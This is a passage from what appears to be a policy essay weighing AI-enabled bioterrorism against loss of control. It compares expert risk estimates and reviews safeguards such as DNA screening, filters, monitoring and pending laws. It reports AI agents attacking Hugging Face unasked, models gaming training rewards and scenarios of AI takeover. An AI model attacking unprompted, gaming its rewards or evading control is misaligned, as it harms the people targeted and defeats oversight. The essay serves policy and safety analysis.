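The most detailed estimates concern misuse in biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these answers from the median expert:

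- 0.3% as a baseline;
- 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments;
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, falling to 0.4% with safeguards.

The experts' 0.4% estimate with safeguards is a reduction from 1.25%, not 1.5%, because they considered safeguards only in scenarios where AI had already helped non-experts make the virus. The estimate also assumes that developers keep the files of their most capable models private and stop users from bypassing the models' protections, and that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Companies have continued to release capable open-weight models, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply today.

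Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of a 1.5% annual risk may overstate the current risk, because they may have assumed that an AI system able to pass the test would also be very useful in a laboratory. The results of Active Site's laboratory trial are a reason to doubt that assumption.

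GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a second estimate, which covers only lone attackers and comes from a simple model combining historical cases with expert judgement. It concludes that the annual chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a dangerous virus and plan an attack. GovAI equates this increase of 0.85 percentage points with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies that the average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

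### Estimates of extinction and takeover

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best.

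After these warnings, Axios collected other people's estimates of the chance that AI leads to doom. Geoffrey Hinton's was 10 to 20%, Elon Musk's about 20% and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25%. Yampolskiy's was 99.99%, while LeCun thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's figure, for example, is for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which some people might survive. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

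Surveys don't rely on a few famous people, but their questions can be just as hard to interpret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the other 62% gave a lower chance. All were assuming that somebody had developed AI that outperforms humans at all tasks.

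At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

METR sounded much calmer in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

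Christiano and METR can both be right, because METR judged one company's models in July 2026, while Christiano was talking about models that companies will build by late 2029. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, a more capable successor may not be safe.

### Why we can't rank these numbers

| Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: 0.3% | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 2028 | None | Mainly misuse |
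| Forecasting Research Institute: 1.5% | Same | 2028 | AI matches top virologists on a test | Mainly misuse |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 0.4% | Same | 2028 | AI helps half of non-experts make a virus, but strong safeguards exist | Mainly misuse |
| GovAI: 1.0% | A lone attacker causes an epidemic | One year | AI greatly helps science graduates | Misuse |
| 2023 survey: at least 10%, according to 38% of respondents | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | No limit given | AI outperforms humans at all tasks | Either |
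| Hubinger: over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None | Either |
| Christiano: "high" | AI takeover, with or without deaths | Three years | None | Loss of control |
| METR: low | Catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models | As of July 2026 | None | Loss of control |

Comparing the epidemic figures with Hubinger's estimate is misleading even over the same period, because extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as the smallest epidemic that counts. If the risk of an epidemic were 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%. That is higher than the 10% in Hubinger's estimate, so misuse might look like the likelier danger. At the 0.3% baseline, the ten-year chance would be only 3%, and misuse might look less likely.

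Several of the estimates could also include the same disaster, so we can't add them to get a total risk. Suppose a misaligned AI system tricked laboratory staff into releasing a virus that killed everyone. Hubinger's figure would cover this, and the institute's might too, because people would have caused the epidemic, though unintentionally. Taken literally, "human-caused" also includes an ordinary laboratory accident, which is neither misuse nor loss of control.

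Estimates also depend on how forecasters classify cases that involve both risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts cases where a person directs an AI system to undermine human control as loss of control, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate an AI takeover from a takeover by people who control AI. A forecaster who followed the first approach would report a higher risk of loss of control than one who followed the second, even if they expected the same events.

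Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest a better way to use partial evidence, though they do not estimate a probability of extinction. They divide a route to disaster into steps, such as the first failure, its spread, people's failure to intervene and the failure to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. For example, the Hugging Face attack makes the first step more plausible but is little evidence of whether humanity could recover from a much larger failure.

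The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel doesn't separate the two risks either. Its question about AI directly causing mass death is defined by what caused the deaths, regardless of who wanted them, so it could cover an attack that a person ordered and an AI agent carried out.

The philosopher Toby Ord used a single threshold and period in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These estimates suggest that Ord considers loss of control the greater threat to humanity's long-term future. But the pandemic figure isn't limited to attacks that use AI, and it leaves out other kinds of misuse, such as a dictator with an automated army. The ranking also covers a century and may not hold for the next ten years.

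### The pace of AI progress

Much of the disagreement about loss of control is over timing. In the podcast study, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term expect humanity to lose control of it if developers build it before solving alignment.

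Researchers who agree about how dangerous AI is can still give very different estimates for the decade if they disagree about when it will arrive. Suppose two researchers agree that AI better than humans at everything would bring a 20% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and that weaker AI would bring none. One gives a 60% chance that the stronger AI arrives early enough to cause the catastrophe by 2036, and the other gives 5%. Their estimates for the decade are then 12% and 1%.

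They might also disagree about the 20%, because safety could improve at the same time as AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them, G = C(AI) − C(control). The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. The two point out that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, since people may have started with a large margin. LeCun's optimism depends on that margin lasting, because he expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies.

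Most of the institute's experts were wrong by more than five years about the virology test, which is a reason not to rely on slow progress. But faster progress would increase both risks. It could give attackers better advice years earlier and lead sooner to systems that people can't control.

### Does the harm need physical work?

Some of the podcast guests based their optimism on physical limits. Two argued that a rapid takeover would need computing infrastructure that takes years to build. Another argued that powerful AI would still depend on people, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. The RAND team made a similar point.

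Such arguments bear more on Hubinger's estimate than on Christiano's, since a takeover could leave people alive and working. Timothy B. Lee forecasts a less than 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. Someone who accepts his forecast can't easily accept a greater than 10% chance of extinction within ten, unless they expect an AI system to kill everyone without regard for its own survival, or expect people to use AI to do it. Ajeya Cotra's forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years is compatible with that chance of extinction, though it doesn't show that AI would want to kill anyone.

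Misuse also depends on physical work. One podcast guest argued that AI can't supply the real-world expertise that biological weapons require. About three-quarters of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had experience of laboratory biology, so they presumably knew how hard the work is. The median expert still expected the risk to rise fivefold if AI passed the virology test. They may have overestimated how far good advice can make up for missing skill, as the virologists did when they predicted the results of Active Site's trial. If a repeat of that trial with 2026 models also found little benefit, the experts would have good reason to lower their 1.5% estimate.

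## Where should safeguards be placed?

If harmful projects depend on human labour, safeguards should go where people and materials have to pass. Someone planning a biological attack with AI, for example, has to open an account with an AI company, order materials and find a place to work. At each point, somebody can ask who they are and turn them away. These safeguards would be fairly useful even if AI systems are the greater danger, because a rogue system would need the same materials to get something physical made. They work less well against harm done entirely through computers, or by people who already run the AI company or the state.

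### Accounts and filters

A company that runs its models on its own servers can check who its customers are, much as a bank does. In April 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for a government identity document before they could build software on some of its most advanced models. Such checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and they let a company give a vaccine laboratory help that it would refuse a stranger. They are largely voluntary in the United States. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computers, but the proposal did not cover people who ask a chatbot for advice.

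Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Some add classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block those that look like work on a weapon. This second layer is useful because a model can fail to refuse, as Claude did when hackers used it for spying and hid the purpose of their requests.

Because dangerous users are very rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly innocent conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10 million conversations about biology are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would stop 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 99% of the conversations it blocked would be innocent. Customer checks can reduce the number of wrongful blocks, because a company can relax the filter for biologists it has verified.

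Developers can also reduce false alarms by starting work on classifiers early. The researcher who drew lessons for METR from Active Site's laboratory trial thinks recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build. If companies deploy them before they are urgently needed, they can use stress tests and customers' complaints to refine them. A company that waits for a trial to show that its model is dangerous would have to build the classifier while people were already using the model.

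Neither measure does much about open-weight models, since their users need no account and can remove the refusals with a little extra training.

### DNA orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from companies, which can screen each order by comparing it with the DNA of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening does not depend on which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all, so it can stop someone whom no AI company could have refused.

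Many suppliers already screen orders, but experts estimated in February that 20% of orders still went unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Two administrations had told scientists with federal grants to buy from companies that screen, but nobody formally checked how well those companies screened.

On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a stricter policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The rules phase in over 340 days, until about 11 October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work, but the government has not given it enough money to do so.

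The policy doesn't apply to anyone without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with text that already exists. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The bill's text (Office of Sen. Cotton, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*) calls screening a stopgap while the government works out a broader approach to biosecurity.

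National rules on DNA screening can affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for scientists to get (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

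Laboratories that run experiments for clients could also vet those clients, and laboratory staff would see the work as well as the order. The November policy covers suppliers of DNA and DNA-making machines, and it does not appear to require these laboratories to vet anyone.

### Insiders and whistleblowers

An AI company's own engineers don't have to get past its filters, because they can retrain the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a thief who steals the model's files is in nearly the same position. Companies can require that no employee copy the files or change the training alone, and a separate team can review the records of who did what.

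California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the files of unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by their own staff. Developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the companies write these plans themselves, so a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model would be best placed to weaken the plan.

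Employees who notice this may be the only people who can warn outsiders. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. In the European Union, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026.

Under the simple model of secrecy described earlier, if legal protection for whistleblowers raised each person's chance of reporting a project from 1% to 3%, the chance that a group of 69 stays silent would fall from 50% to 12%. For a group of ten, it would fall only from 90% to 74%. Such protection therefore helps least against the projects that AI makes possible by replacing most of the staff. It also does little for people whose ruler controls the courts.

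Federal law could add to these protections or weaken them. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper thinks the overridden laws could include those on frontier developers.

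### Keeping AI away from weapons and power stations

In the discussion under his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues that we should avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure, instead of trying to prevent anybody from creating hostile AI. He isn't sure people will have the foresight and discipline to do this.

This proposal is attractive because nobody has to work out what an AI system's goals are or who is directing it. If software can't fire the missiles, neither a rogue AI nor a hacker with an obedient one can fire them through that software. The proposal would also keep in place the soldiers and engineers whose refusal to cooperate has sometimes stopped rulers.

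One reader objected that Lee was asking for much more than he seemed to realise, because keeping AI out of the physical world would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could add to the economy. The reader preferred alignment, which would preserve those gains, but admitted that alignment might not work.

One reader suggested a cheaper rule, that only a person on the site should be able to control a repair robot, with one operator for up to ten robots. At that ratio, 100 million robots would need 10 million operators, enough to bring back much of the human-labour bottleneck. Another reader replied that a hidden wireless connection is hard to detect, and that some companies or countries would cheat. That reader thought it would be easier to ban robots with human-level dexterity, since inspectors could see what a robot can do with its hands, but accepted that the economic cost would be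 huge.

Lee's rule is more practical for weapons than for infrastructure, because governments buy most weapons. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, a bill proposed in June 2026 that would limit the American military's use of AI in lethal strikes. Infrastructure needs more than a decision not to put AI in charge, because agents can break into systems that nobody meant to give them. Operators would also have to disconnect the most important controls from the internet, as one of Lee's readers proposed, and keep enough staff to run them by hand.

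### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly for defences outside the AI system in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse, because a model often lacks information about what its work is for. A fraudulent email, for example, may read like an honest one. The harm depends on the link the criminal adds and who receives the email, and the model may not have access to either. Email filters and web browsers have access to more of this information, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

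They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They think such a policy would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would make everyone depend on a few companies whose failure could be disastrous. They would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause.

The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 quotes on the new screening policy, takes a similar view of epidemics. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate. Manual switches in a substation likewise work after a storm, a hacker's attack or an agent's mistake.

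Resilience helps less against harm that people can't recover from. Society can learn from a bad blackout and rebuild, but it might not be able to after an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and their confidence that institutions can adapt depends partly on AI being adopted slowly. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from a flawed test to a real victim within days. Still, someone who expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do has even more reason to want backups that work without computers.

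### Why work on the AI systems can't wait

Checking customers or DNA orders would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face. Preventing such attacks takes alignment training and monitoring of the systems themselves. Monitoring means that people or other software watch what an agent does and stop it if necessary, in case the training has failed.

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on the results. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records of them so that others can learn from failures.

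A shutdown requirement could take effect quickly, but alignment research is slow. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, then dissolved it less than a year later. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, then by the end of a four-year research programme started today, agents could complete tasks more than 100 times as long as they can now. Researchers therefore have to begin well before the systems they are worried about are built.

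If AI will need human labour for another 30 years, researchers have longer to prevent extinction, and it is reasonable to treat that work as less urgent. The delay doesn't give them longer to prevent cyberattacks or a takeover by a system that still relies on human workers.

### Could alignment make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry, described earlier, is that alignment makes AI systems easier for a would-be dictator to steer. They give several reasons to expect this problem in practice:

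- **Whoever holds the tools chooses the goal.** A method called representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same method can do the reverse.
- **Helpful systems help bad people too.** Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first two make a model more useful to an attacker, and only the third holds it back.
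- **Correctable systems have no fixed loyalty.** Safety researchers often want an AI to accept correction from people. Someone who seized control of such a system could "correct" it to serve a new aim.

Developers can also train a model to resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a highly capable agent that aimed to resist misuse would usually succeed. But customers may not want an assistant that refuses their instructions, and the training may only partly work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are especially worried about a system that follows instructions well enough to carry out a complicated plan but isn't robust enough to refuse a bad one.

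A system that follows its owner's changing wishes is less likely to drift away from what people want, but it is better suited to a tyrant's long campaign. A system that keeps the goals it started with is harder to redirect, though those goals may be wrong or go out of date.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, and on AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if its goals are bad. They also suggest aligning AI with the interests of everyone it could affect, not just its owner. That would remove the conflict in principle, but an owner with access to the model could retrain it.

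They are more hopeful about laws and institutions. Independent risk assessments, legal liability, customer checks and less intense competition between developers could all reduce one risk without increasing the other. They expect these measures to affect misuse more than a sudden takeover, because misuse depends on who has access and who is watching them, whereas society would have little influence over a hostile system already powerful enough to win.

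Open-weight models are an exception. Publishing a model's weights helps attackers, but it also lets independent researchers study safety and makes it harder for a few people to keep the best AI for themselves. Someone worried mainly about lone attackers and someone worried mainly about dictators could therefore disagree about open weights while agreeing about everything else.

Today's models show less of this trade-off because companies use much the same training to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse dangerous ones. A chatbot that did neither would be less useful and, in some ways, less safe. The trade-off is strongest where one person controls both the training and the machines.

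### Which safeguards work against whom?

The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard would work in four cases. It assumes that somebody applies the safeguard competently.

| Safeguard | Person using a hosted model | Person using an open-weight model | Agent acting unasked | Ruler or company insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Useful | Little use after download | Little use | Little use |
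| Refusals and misuse filters | Useful, but people can trick them | User can remove them | Some use if the agent recognises the harm | Insider can remove them |
| Screening DNA orders | Useful for biological harm | Useful for biological harm | Useful if it needs DNA | Little use against a state |
| Insider controls | No use | No use | Some use, by limiting what agents can reach | Useful, unless the person at the top sets the rules |
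| Whistleblower protection | Little use | Little use | Useful if the developer hides the problem | Useful while courts are independent |
| Keeping AI out of weapons and infrastructure | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful, but a ruler may refuse |
| Resilience | Useful | Useful | Useful, if people can still recover | Some use |
| Alignment training | Mixed | User can undo it | Useful | May help the ruler |
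| Monitoring and shutdown | Useful | Little use | Useful if somebody is watching | Useful only if others control it |

AI companies' own safeguards work best against their customers and worst against people who download a model, so protection against the latter has to come mostly from screening and resilience. Nearly every safeguard listed for rulers depends on someone else being able to enforce it.

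### Which cases do the laws reach?

Frontier AI laws mostly put duties on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states and other countries that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both follow this approach. The Paypers reported in November that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days.

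These laws cover misuse of a hosted model and harm by a developer's own agents. They can also require the developer of a large open-weight model to assess the danger before releasing it, but they can't make the people who download it keep the safeguards. SB 53 also covers some insider risks, but because it excludes lawful federal activity, it doesn't cover many of the ways a president might misuse AI.

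The code of practice under the EU's AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. But the Act doesn't apply to military and national security uses, and it exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this second exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. If they are right, the Act might not apply to the best-known case of AI agents attacking a company without being told to.

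Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act:** this sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53.
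- **MONITOR Act:** developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it.
- **SAFE AI Act:** government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them even internally. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended harm to others.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in addressing AI agents that act without being asked. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The sponsors released only an outline on 19 November, which includes emergency powers for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).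 Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, agents could complete tasks about six times as long as they can now if progress continues at its recent rate.

Anthropic has pitched a narrower bill to Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above California's thresholds from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The bill covers both misuse and loss of control, but a gradual seizure of power might never count as an imminent risk.

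Proposals that give officials power over AI companies also do little to restrain the officials themselves. A government that can decide which models the public may use could keep better ones for its own agencies. The bill on lethal strikes comes closer to limiting what a ruler could do, but to become law it would need a president to sign it or Congress to override a veto.

### The larger risk need not come first

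A smaller risk should come before a larger one if the same effort would reduce the total danger more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one risk has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, another has a 1% chance, and the catastrophes would be equally bad. If a given amount of effort could remove either a tenth of the first risk or four tenths of the second, working on the second would reduce the total danger by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.2.

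That changes if the larger risk would also kill more than twice as many people. It can also change as the work proceeds. If each further unit of effort removed 40% of what remained of the smaller risk, the second unit would reduce it by 0.24 points and the third by only 0.14, so the third would do more good if it went to the larger risk.

The biosecurity experts described earlier expected strong safeguards to cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds in one scenario, which is some evidence that safeguards could reduce misuse a lot. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for alignment or for monitoring agents. That is no reason to assume this work achieves little, particularly as some of it is useful only if researchers start early. The two kinds of work also compete less than the example implies, because a specialist in screening DNA orders would probably not be much good at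 monitoring agents.
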